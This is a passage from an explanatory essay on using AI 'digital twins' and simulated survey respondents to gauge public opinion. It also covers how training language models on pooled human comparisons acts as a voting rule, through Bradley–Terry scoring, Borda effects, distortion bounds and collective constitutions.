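Even the twins' average answers were rough, typically differing from people's by about a third of a standard deviation, a common measure of how widely answers spread. Peng and colleagues calculate that asking about ten people would give a similarly accurate average. Some of the errors also leaned in one direction, so a town couldn't remove them by adding more twins. For example, the twins were more willing than their human counterparts to pay taxes for better healthcare and more accepting of hiring algorithms.

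### What the twins miss

Perhaps people are simply too inconsistent to predict. Ahn and colleagues tested this explanation by splitting each answer into parts:

answer = average answer + general tendency + question-specific view + noise

Suppose a resident rates the three plans for the valley from 0 to 100.

| Plan | Average answer | Her general tendency | Her question-specific view | Noise | Her answer |
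|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reservoir | 60 | +5 | +20 | −3 | 82 |
| Housing | 50 | +5 | −25 | +4 | 34 |
| Wild valley | 40 | +5 | +5 | −1 | 49 |

She rates everything a little higher than other people do, which doesn't affect her ranking. But her views on particular questions lead her to rank the wild valley above housing, while the average ratings put it below. A twin that gave the average answers would have an accuracy of 0.84 by the Columbia measure but would swap her second and third choices.

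If the town asked her again a month later, the noise would change and the rest would stay the same. Ahn and colleagues used this fact to measure each part. They had data from about 2,000 people who had answered the same questions twice, typically four weeks apart. They subtracted the average answer to each question, which left each person's deviation from it. If the noise on the two occasions is unrelated, the correlation between the two sets of deviations equals the stable share of their variance:

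r = stable variance / (stable variance + noise variance)

The correlation between people's answers a month apart was 0.612, so 61.2% of the variance was stable and 38.8% was noise. Of the stable part, 6.4 points came from general tendencies and 54.8 from views on specific questions. The twins recovered only about a tenth of the question-specific part, whereas people's own earlier answers to the same questions recovered 58%. People's inconsistency therefore explains some of the twins' errors, but most of what the twins missed was opinion that people still held a month later.

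The twins in this test ran on GPT-4.1-mini. Ahn and colleagues also compared models on the Columbia questions, including GPT-4.1, GPT-5, DeepSeek, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 3 Pro. GPT-4.1 did best, and its predictions explained 4.4% of the variance in people's deviations. Fine-tuning made the answers more varied, but the two fine-tuned models they examined recovered less of people's question-specific views than the original models did.

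A standard statistical method, ridge regression, explained 9% on the same questions. It had the advantage of learning from other participants' answers to the question it was predicting. A council could gain the same advantage by surveying some residents about the valley and using their answers to predict other residents' answers.

On ten questions about which policies people supported, the twins recovered about a quarter of the question-specific part, compared with less than 1% on 29 questions about other subjects. This makes sense because the twins' data included each person's party and ideology, which predict views on policy better than they predict most other things. The Columbia study's political results may have been weak because its questions were different. One of its political studies, for instance, was about what people thought of donors who give to both parties.

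### A newer model and a longer interview

In November 2026 Park and colleagues published a rewritten version of their study that used Claude Opus 5.5, an Anthropic model much newer than the models discussed above. They removed survey questions that overlapped substantially with the interview, then measured how often each method matched people's exact answers.

| Method | Answers matched |
|---|---|
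| Most common answer to each question | 59.3% |
| Twin with demographic facts | 60.4% |
| Twin with a two-hour interview | 69.4% |
| Twin with the interview and other survey answers | 72.8% |
| The person herself, two weeks later | 79.5% |

With only demographic facts, even this newer model did barely better than guessing the most common answer. But when it had both people's interview and survey answers, it closed about two thirds of the gap between that baseline and how consistently people repeated their own answers. This is the best evidence so far that twins can capture individual opinions.

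This result doesn't contradict the finding that twins recover only a tenth of people's question-specific views, since the two studies used different measures and different data. The interviews covered people's life stories and their views on social issues. They contained the answer to about one survey question in ten and gave some basis for inferring the answer to another four in ten. Ahn and colleagues likewise argue that personal data help only when they are related to the question. In economic games played for real money, the interviews didn't help, and no twin was clearly more accurate than guessing that everyone would make the average choice.

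A twin that could predict views on the valley would therefore probably need an interview about water, housing and landscape. A council already interviewing a resident could ask her about the valley directly. The interview would be more useful if the council expected dozens of related decisions later. It might not need to be long, since Park and colleagues' twins still matched 67.1% of answers after 80% of each transcript was randomly deleted. No interview, however, could capture a walker's tacit knowledge of what she would miss.

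### Brazilian volunteers and party lines

*Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (Gudiño-Rosero, 2026) describes an experiment by Gudiño, Grandi and Hidalgo that provides more favourable evidence about policy. During Brazil's 2022 presidential election, a website showed 267 volunteers pairs of policy proposals and asked which they preferred. The 67 proposals came from the programmes of the two main candidates, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva and Jair Bolsonaro. The researchers fine-tuned six language models on the choices of half the volunteers, then used the models to predict the other half's choices from facts such as age, education and political orientation.

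The most accurate model, LLaMA-2, predicted 76.7% of the choices correctly. The models were more accurate than a party-line rule in 21 of 24 comparisons. The rule assumes that left-wing volunteers always choose Lula's proposals and conservatives always choose Bolsonaro's. When left-wing volunteers chose between one of Lula's proposals and one from outside his programme, every model was right at least 80% of the time, compared with 71% for the rule. The models also correctly predicted 65% to 77% of choices between two proposals by the same candidate, for which the rule makes no prediction.

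People's views on policy clearly don't always follow party lines, and the models captured some of the departures. But the party-line rule is a weak baseline because, unlike the rule, the models could learn from the first half of the volunteers which proposals were popular overall. A harder test would compare the models with a rule that always picks the more popular proposal.

Learning what is popular is very useful for estimating a group's preferences. The researchers scored each proposal by the share of its comparisons that it won. A random 5% of the volunteers is about 13 people, so each proposal appears in about 13 comparisons and its score depends mostly on chance. Scores from samples of this size explained about 30% of the variation in the scores from all 267 volunteers. Adding a model's predictions for another fifth of the volunteers raised this to about 75%. With a sample of a quarter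 of the volunteers, the gain was only 7 to 10 percentage points.

The 267 participants chose to visit a website, and most were not conservatives, so these results don't show that a model can estimate what Brazilians want. All six models were more accurate for liberals and graduates than for other volunteers. Some answers also changed when the researchers swapped the order of the two proposals.

### Simulated publics that agree too much

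The Brazilian models learned from real choices in the same experiment. When researchers instead replace a survey with a model given only demographic facts, the averages may look reasonable while much of the disagreement disappears.

Lam, Voo and Ma (2026), in *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling*, simulated 2,012 Singaporeans with GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model from March 2026. The simulated averages differed from the real ones by about 0.4 standard deviations, but the simulated answers had only 23% to 24% of the real spread. Real respondents were divided on whether immigrants fill important job vacancies, with an average of 1.24 on a scale from 0 (disagree) to 2 (agree). Almost every simulated respondent agreed, so a ministry using this sample would have concluded that there was hardly any opposition.

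When simulated people do disagree, their answers depend too heavily on which groups they belong to. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *When Synthetic Users Fail*, found that Americans' political leanings explain about 1.5% of the variation in their confidence in banks, but up to 67% of the variation in simulated answers. None of the four models tested predicted individuals' answers better than statistical methods that used the same demographic facts. On questions about values in 63 countries, the models were 11 to 22 percentage points less accurate.

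A newer model had the same problem. Bang, Kim and Min (2026), in *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation*, tested OpenAI's GPT-6.1-Sol in October 2026. Party explained 7.6 times as much of the variation in its answers as in real people's, and the spread of opinion within each party was less than half the real spread. Two smaller models were less extreme. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because GPT-6.1-Sol answered all of a person's questions at once and with little reasoning, but it gives no sign that the problem is disappearing as models improve.

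Making the answers more random increases their variety, but on one of the smaller models it also made simulated people much less consistent than real ones when asked the same question twice. Bang and colleagues instead gave each simulated person lasting quirks, such as being more liberal on taxes than the rest of her party. This made the simulated public more realistic, but it didn't help the model predict any real person, because the researchers assigned the quirks at random.

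Even a sample with the right share of support for every plan may contain the wrong combinations of views. In *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents*, Kumagae and Kaneko (2026) used answers to 100 questions to find the simulated person most similar to each real one. For the real people hardest to match, the nearest simulated person was 20% to 37% further away than the nearest other real person. In the main tests, all six models did worse than a program that drew each answer separately from the real totals.

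Combinations of preferences matter when a council is looking for a compromise. A simulated town could show the correct support for the reservoir and for protecting the churchyard, yet include nobody who would accept the reservoir if the town protected the churchyard.

Detailed personal data reduce these problems but don't eliminate them. In the November 2026 study by Park and colleagues, the answers of twins given only demographic facts had 70% of the spread of real people's answers, and adding interviews and surveys raised this to 87%. The link between ideology and other attitudes also became more realistic but was still too strong.

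### A correct prediction is not consent

Suppose a twin correctly predicts that a walker would accept the reservoir if the council built her a new path along the ridge. The council still doesn't have her consent. She has to give it herself. Before deciding, she can ask questions or demand a better path, and she can refuse without explaining why. A surgeon who is certain that a patient would agree to an operation still has to ask, unless the patient is unable to answer.

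Discussion can also change what people want, as it often did in the deliberative polls. A twin built from what people said before the weekend might have perfectly predicted their preferences at the time and still been wrong about what they wanted afterward.

But elected representatives also act on guesses. A councillor voting on the valley has probably spoken to only a small fraction of the residents, and her voters had to accept her whole programme, including parts they disliked. Gudiño-Rosero presents twins as another kind of intermediary, which could represent a citizen's views on each policy separately. If a twin guesses a resident's views better than the councillor does, it seems odd to object that it is only guessing.

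This reply is right that a democracy doesn't need everyone's consent to every decision, but a councillor's authority comes from an election, not from the accuracy of her guesses. Residents can question her in public and vote her out. A twin could have some of the same authority if a resident chose to appoint it and could see how it voted, overrule it, or dismiss it. If the council builds twins of people who never answered its letters, those people haven't authorised the twins and may not even know they exist.

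Evidence is limited on whether people want this kind of representative. Gudiño-Rosero cites a 2024 study in which over 60% of participants would approve of giving AI a quarter of the weight in a decision and politicians the rest. But an "AI Mayor" in Tama City, near Tokyo, got 4,013 votes in 2018 and only 516 in 2022. That was a single system meant to serve everyone, so we can infer little from its results about whether people would trust a twin of their own.

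Twins could also make errors harder to correct. Councillors guess wrong in different ways and argue with each other about it. If one model runs every resident's twin, thousands of votes may share the same error, which would look like broad public support. The Columbia twins shared such an error when they overstated people's willingness to pay taxes for healthcare.

Predictions are easier to defend when the council uses them to decide whom to ask. If the twins predict that families near the churchyard would accept moving the graves, the council can visit those families and ask. If the families say no, the council should accept their answer over the prediction.

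## Which preferences win when a learning system is trained on many people's judgements?

When developers pool many people's judgements to train one AI system, the answer people choose most often in comparisons gets the highest score, even if those who dislike it care much more than those who prefer it. Which answer that is can also depend on the alternatives the developers included. Unlike a digital twin, which imitates one person, an ordinary chatbot has learned from thousands of people, and their judgements help shape its reply when a resident asks whether the town should flood the valley.

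### Training on comparisons

The usual method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, has three steps:

1. A language model writes two answers to the same question, and a person, often a paid contractor, picks the one she prefers.
2. Developers pool many such choices and train a second model, the reward model, to give each answer a score that predicts them.
3. They adjust the language model so that it produces high-scoring answers more often, with a penalty for drifting too far from how it wrote before.

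The second step usually relies on the Bradley–Terry formula, named after two statisticians who published it in 1952. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two answers, then

chance that a person picks A = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

When two options have equal scores, each has a 50% chance of being chosen. A one-point lead raises the higher-scoring option's chance to 73%, and a three-point lead raises it to 95%. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as likely as possible.

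The system learns one score per answer for everybody. This makes sense if people want the same thing and occasionally make mistakes, as when checking a sum. But Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, point out that when people really disagree, fitting a single score combines their preferences into a collective one. Training therefore applies an aggregation rule, whether or not the developers meant to choose one.

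### A majority that cares less

Suppose 60% of people prefer answer A by 3 units of utility and 40% prefer answer B by 10. Each person chooses between them according to the Bradley–Terry formula, using her own utilities as the scores.

| Share of people | Preference | Chance of picking A |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | A by 3 units | 95.3% |
| 40% | B by 10 units | 0.005% |

The 60% of people who prefer A choose it 95.3% of the time, and the 40% who prefer B choose A 0.005% of the time. A therefore wins about 57% of the pooled comparisons (0.6 × 95.3% + 0.4 × 0.005%), and training gives it a score about 0.29 higher than B's. But average utility is 2.2 units higher under B (0.4 × 10 − 0.6 × 3), because the minority prefers B by 10 units while the majority prefers A by only 3.

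Collecting more comparisons wouldn't reveal the mistake. In a hypothetical second population where everyone prefers A by 0.29 units, A would also win 57% of the comparisons, but it would have the higher average utility. If the data are anonymous, developers can't tell the two populations apart.

The shape of the formula causes the trouble. Raising a preference from 3 units to 10 raises the chance of acting on it only from 95% to nearly 100%, so the extra strength barely shows up in the totals. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) proved a more general result in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*. If there are at least two answers and two types of people, and the chance of picking an answer varies continuously with the difference in utility, anonymous choices can't reliably reveal which answer has the higher average utility.

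Knowing which choices came from the same person helps tell the two populations apart. If everyone compared A and B twice, deciding afresh each time, about 95% of people in the first population would give the same answer both times, compared with 51% in the second. Halpern and colleagues describe results showing that, under some further assumptions, two comparisons per person are enough to work out the mix of preferences in a population. The time people take to choose may also indicate how strongly they feel. Very strong preferences would still be hard to measure, though. Someone who prefers B by 10 units picks A about once in 22,000 comparisons, so telling her from someone who prefers it by 20 would take an enormous number of choices.

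The example also assumes that a unit means the same for everyone. In this model, a person's units describe how consistently she chooses, so a decisive person with mild feelings looks like someone who cares deeply. Adding up the units treats consistency as a measure of welfare, another interpersonal comparison that choices alone can't justify.

The third step of training can then increase the majority's advantage. In the simplest model of that step, developers multiply the original chance of each answer by e^(k × score), where a larger k means a weaker penalty for drifting from the original system, and rescale the results to add up to 100%. If the system originally gave A and B equally often, it now gives A 57% of the time when k is 1. When k is 10, it gives A 95% of the time, so the 40% who strongly prefer B hardly ever see it.

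### Which answers were compared?

With more than two answers, pooled training follows Borda's rule, which scores an option by adding up how many others each voter ranks below it. Halpern and colleagues present this result for an ideal case, where comparisons are unlimited and the reward model can give each answer any score. The rewards then rank the answers by how often each beats another chosen at random from those being compared.

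If an answer's predicted win rate differed from its actual one, raising or lowering its score would improve the fit. So at the best fit, the two rates are equal for every answer. All the answers face the same mix of rivals, and against that mix a higher score always means a higher predicted win rate. The answers that win more often must therefore have the higher scores.

This makes the result sensitive to the mix. In an example from Shirali and colleagues, two types of people are equally common and have these utilities:

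| | First type | Second type | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer 1 | 6 | 3 | 4.5 |
| Answer 2 | 1 | 9 | 5 |
| Answer 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

Suppose developers draw answers 1 and 2 equally often and answer 3 only 2% of the time, and answer 2 gets the highest score. If they raise answer 3's share to 4%, answer 1 overtakes answer 2, even though nobody's preferences have changed. Answer 1 beats answer 3 more often than answer 2 does (57% against 52%), so more comparisons with answer 3 raise its score relative to answer 2's. Such a small change affects the ranking only because answers 1 and 2 are almost tied when compared with each other.

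Pooling can also favour answers that few people love. Shirali and colleagues imagine three equal groups judging summaries. One group strongly prefers long summaries, another strongly prefers short ones, and the third slightly prefers a medium length. Medium summaries get the highest pooled score, even though long and short ones each have higher average utility. Medium may be a good compromise if the aim is to avoid annoying anyone, but developers would be wrong to think they had maximized average satisfaction.

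The researchers found the same pattern in a survey that asked 5,101 Americans how likely they were to consider an electric car. They inferred how much Republicans, Democrats and others liked each response, then simulated comparisons pooled across the groups. "Not too likely" came first, although each group ranked it only second or third. A modest change in the mix of comparisons changed the winner. This is evidence that realistic opinions can cause the problem, but the strengths of preference were estimates, and the survey asked about buying a car rather than judging a chatbot.

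Near-copies of an answer can change the scores too, as duplicates do under Borda's rule. Halpern and colleagues describe a remedy that gives an answer less weight when many others are similar to it, so adding another paraphrase changes the scores very little. However, the remedy depends on how similarity is defined. A measure based on shared words would treat two answers about the churchyard as copies even if they differed by a single "not".

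Real reward models also can't score each answer independently, because they score answers by features, and a feature's weight affects every answer that has it. Even if everybody prefers one answer to another, the weights that best fit all the other comparisons may put the two in the wrong order. The pooled reward then violates the Pareto principle, which Borda's rule never does. The cleanest proof covers reward models that add up weighted features, though later work extended it to more flexible models.

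### How much average utility can pooling lose?

In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) measured the damage in the worst case. They assumed that everyone's utilities lie between 0 and 1 and that people choose by the Bradley–Terry formula after multiplying each difference in utility by a number β. The higher β is, the more reliably people pick the answer they prefer. When the difference in utility is as large as possible, they pick it 73% of the time with β at 1 and 99% of the time with β at 5.

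They defined distortion as

distortion = highest achievable average utility / average utility under the trained model

for whichever population makes this ratio largest. A distortion of 5 means that people might get only a fifth of the average utility they could have had.

The earlier example fits this framework if β is 10. The majority's preference for A is then worth 0.3 and the minority's preference for B is worth 1. If everyone gets nothing from the answer they like less, the average utility is 0.18 for A and 0.4 for B, so choosing A gives a ratio of about 2.2.

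Gölz and colleagues compared pooled training with Nash learning, which doesn't give each answer a single score. In Nash learning, developers train a model to predict how often people would prefer one answer to another. They then look for a way of answering that no other would beat more than half the time. If one answer beats every other, the system always gives it. If the answers form a cycle, as they do for the town's three groups, the system mixes them. It would recommend the reservoir, the housing and the wild valley a third of the time each.

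For large β, the worst cases are roughly as follows:

| Method | Free to give any answer | Must stay close to the original model |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled training | Between β and β²/4 | Can grow exponentially with β |
| Nash learning | β/2 | β/2 |

If each person supplies one comparison and there are many possible answers, no method can guarantee an average utility within a factor smaller than about β/2 of the best possible. To prove this, Gölz and colleagues imagine a small minority that gets a utility of 1 from one special answer and nothing from the rest. Everyone else gets nothing from the special answer and a little from each of the others. The researchers balance the groups so that every answer wins exactly half its comparisons. No method can then identify the special answer from the data, although its average utility is about β/2 times that of any other.

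Nash learning has the best possible guarantee, but it doesn't recover strength of preference either. In the 60–40 example it would always give A, because A wins 57% of the time and there are only two answers. It has an advantage over pooled training when there are more than two answers.

The exponential loss arises when developers compare answers the model doesn't usually give. Suppose most comparisons involve answer C, which the model almost never produces and can't start producing without drifting too far from its current behaviour. The scores of A and B then depend mostly on how often each beats C. A tiny group that loves B may give it a few more wins against C than A gets, so B scores higher. But the model has to choose between A and B, and A may be far better on average.

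Oko, Ulichney and colleagues replied in *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* (2026) that this mismatch, rather than pooling itself, causes the exponential loss. Haghtalab worked on both papers. The reply analyses pooled training with clipped rewards, which limit extreme scores. In the case the paper treats as representative, the worst loss grows roughly in proportion to β × B, where B measures how far the compared answers differ from the model's own. If no answer is more than 20 times as common in one set as in the other, B is about 3. When the two sets match, distortion is at most a constant multiple of β, so pooled training is nearly as good as any method could be. The paper describes the loss under a mismatch as "relatively moderate" unless the mismatch is extreme.

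This is a convincing defence against the most alarming result, and it suggests that developers should mostly compare answers their own model gives. But the β/2 limit still holds. Both papers study worst cases and averages, so they don't show how large the loss is for a typical chatbot or which users bear it.

### Keeping people's preferences separate

If developers record who made each choice, they can estimate each person's preferences before deciding how to combine them. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) works out several ways to do this. It assumes that a person's utility is a weighted sum of an outcome's features, such as a kidney patient's age and time on the waiting list. Developers can then summarize a system's decisions by listing how much of each feature they deliver, and each person's welfare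 is a weighted sum of those amounts.

This makes it fairly easy to maximize total welfare while limiting how much any person or group loses. Developers could also pick one person at random and follow her preferences. That gives nobody a reason to lie and requires no comparison of how strongly people feel, but it would leave the valley's future to chance. The examples used to illustrate the rules draw on real preferences about kidneys, food donations, chatbot answers and trolley problems. Somebody still has to choose each person's weight and the limit on losses.

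### Voting on principles

Other researchers have asked people for principles or values instead of comparisons. The first large attempt was Collective Constitutional AI, a 2023 experiment by the AI company Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project. It built on Constitutional AI, in which a language model judges which of two answers better follows a written list of principles, and developers then train a model on those judgements.

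For *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,002 American adults who had heard of generative AI. Participants used a version of Polis to propose 1,127 rules for a chatbot and cast 38,252 votes on them. The researchers removed duplicates and unusable statements, leaving 275. Polis found two clusters of participants. The researchers took the statements with the highest consensus scores until they had 95 distinct ideas, the number in Anthropic's own constitution, then merged similar ones.

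To be included, a statement needed a score of about 0.72, or roughly 85% agreement in each cluster. That is much stricter than a majority, though *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) calls the method a kind of majority rule. But a principle that mattered a great deal to one cluster was excluded if the other disliked it.

Huang and colleagues trained one model on the public's constitution and another on Anthropic's. The public's model showed less bias on nine social dimensions and scored about the same on tests of language, mathematics, helpfulness and harmlessness. The researchers had no direct measure of whether it followed the principles people had voted for, and *C3AI* (2025) noted that nobody had yet studied how closely such models follow a particular principle. The experiment therefore showed that a model can be trained on public input without becoming less capable, but it did not show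 that the model behaved as the public wanted.

This method replaces a common scale of utility with the assumption that people who agree with the same sentence want the same conduct. That is doubtful for vague sentences. One popular statement was that the AI should always do the right thing, which gives a chatbot no guidance on answering a question about abortion. The constitution also has no rule for which principle should give way when two conflict.

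### Asking which value is wiser

Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, tried to get behind people's slogans. They asked 500 Americans how ChatGPT should respond to one of three difficult requests, including one from a Christian girl considering an abortion. The procedure went like this:

1. A chatbot running on GPT-4 asked each participant about choices she had made and what she had paid attention to in making them.
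2. It turned her answers into a "values card", a short list of things to attend to. One participant began by calling abortion murder, but went on to talk about how her faith had matured.
3. GPT-4 wrote stories about people who moved from one value to another, and participants said whether the person in the story had become wiser.
4. If most of them said yes, the researchers drew an arrow from the first value to the second. The resulting network is called a moral graph.
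5. They ranked the values with PageRank, a method devised for ranking web pages. A value scores highly if people judge it wiser than other values that also score highly.

If people think B is wiser than A and C is wiser than B, the method gives C some credit for beating A, even if nobody compared them. Instead of relying on a common scale, it assumes that people can agree on what counts as a gain in wisdom and that such gains are transitive.

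The final graph had 85 values, 100 arrows and only one small cycle. When participants saw their own value beside one that others had judged wiser and one judged less wise, 89% said their value's position was fair. "Informed autonomy", the value most often expressed by women who had considered an abortion, rose to the top as the researchers added more people's judgements, but it slipped slightly under a simple count of votes.

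These are encouraging signs of legitimacy, but GPT-4 wrote each story to make the change look like a gain in wisdom, so participants may partly have been responding to a persuasive story. Showing some of them the same change in reverse would help test this. Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge the risk of bias. They didn't train a model on the graph, so the study can't show whether people would like how such a model behaves.

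The approach works better for advice than for the valley dispute. A chatbot can help the girl think about both her faith and her independence. But in the valley, a well-owner may focus on whether every household has water, and a parent may focus on whether the living can visit their dead. Neither value looks like a wiser version of the other. Klingefjord and colleagues left out the conflicts they couldn't resolve, which made up about 4% of the graph. They suggest voting or separate models for the cycles that such disputes may produce.

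### Thick models of value

The three researchers who developed the moral graph later joined a larger group to argue for "thick models of value". In *Full-Stack Alignment*, Edelman, Tan and colleagues (2025) object that a preference ordering can't distinguish a value from an addiction. Someone who scrolls through social media all night may appear to prefer scrolling to seeing friends. They also object to lists of principles in plain text, because a word such as "helpful" can mean giving a student the answers or making sure she learns.

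A thick model would record why people value something, how their values fit together, and which social norms apply. For example, an AI assistant might ask whether a user who wants to be healthy cares about living longer or about enjoying physical activity. Edelman and colleagues suggest several tests for a value or a norm. It might have to be part of living well, not just a means to something else, come from a practice that a community really accepts, or improve on an earlier value by correcting an oversight.

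The paper describes more than one way to combine the results. Its main example is the moral graph, and another is to have AI systems work out which rules the people affected could justify to each other. These methods assume that people can agree on the form of a value, and on what would improve it, without agreeing on which values matter most. The paper reports no new experiment, and in its comparison of approaches it describes thick models as "still mostly theoretical".

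The criticism of preferences is strong, since nobody thinks a compulsion deserves the same weight as a considered choice. But the remedy requires deciding which preferences to exclude, and, as Arrow pointed out, that is itself a value judgement. A designer who dismisses "family values" as a slogan may be discarding what a participant meant to say. A thick model at least makes such decisions visible, so people can dispute them.

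### One model or several?

Researchers now broadly accept that training on people's judgements involves social choice, but they haven't agreed on a replacement for pooling. In *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*, An and Du (2026) argue that a loss function, the measure of error that training tries to reduce, acts as an aggregation rule. They list 18 open problems, including how to stop people from manipulating a learned rule and how to check that it still treats people fairly when conditions change. A voting rule can be proved to treat all voters alike, but a trained system may do so only on the examples its developers tried.

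Halpern and colleagues describe growing interest in training several reward models, each for a different group or mix of preferences. A chatbot could then show a user several answers, pick the one that best fits her, or draft a consensus statement, as generative social choice does. Other researchers adapt a shared model to each user, using a few of her choices.

Personalization avoids forcing one answer on people who can each have their own. One resident may want a long summary of the engineer's report and another a short one, and both can get what they want without either losing anything. But Halpern and colleagues warn that personalization can also narrow what people read and reinforce what they already think. If the walkers' chatbot mostly tells them about birds and the parents' mostly about house prices, they may know less about each other's reasons when they meet to decide on the valley.
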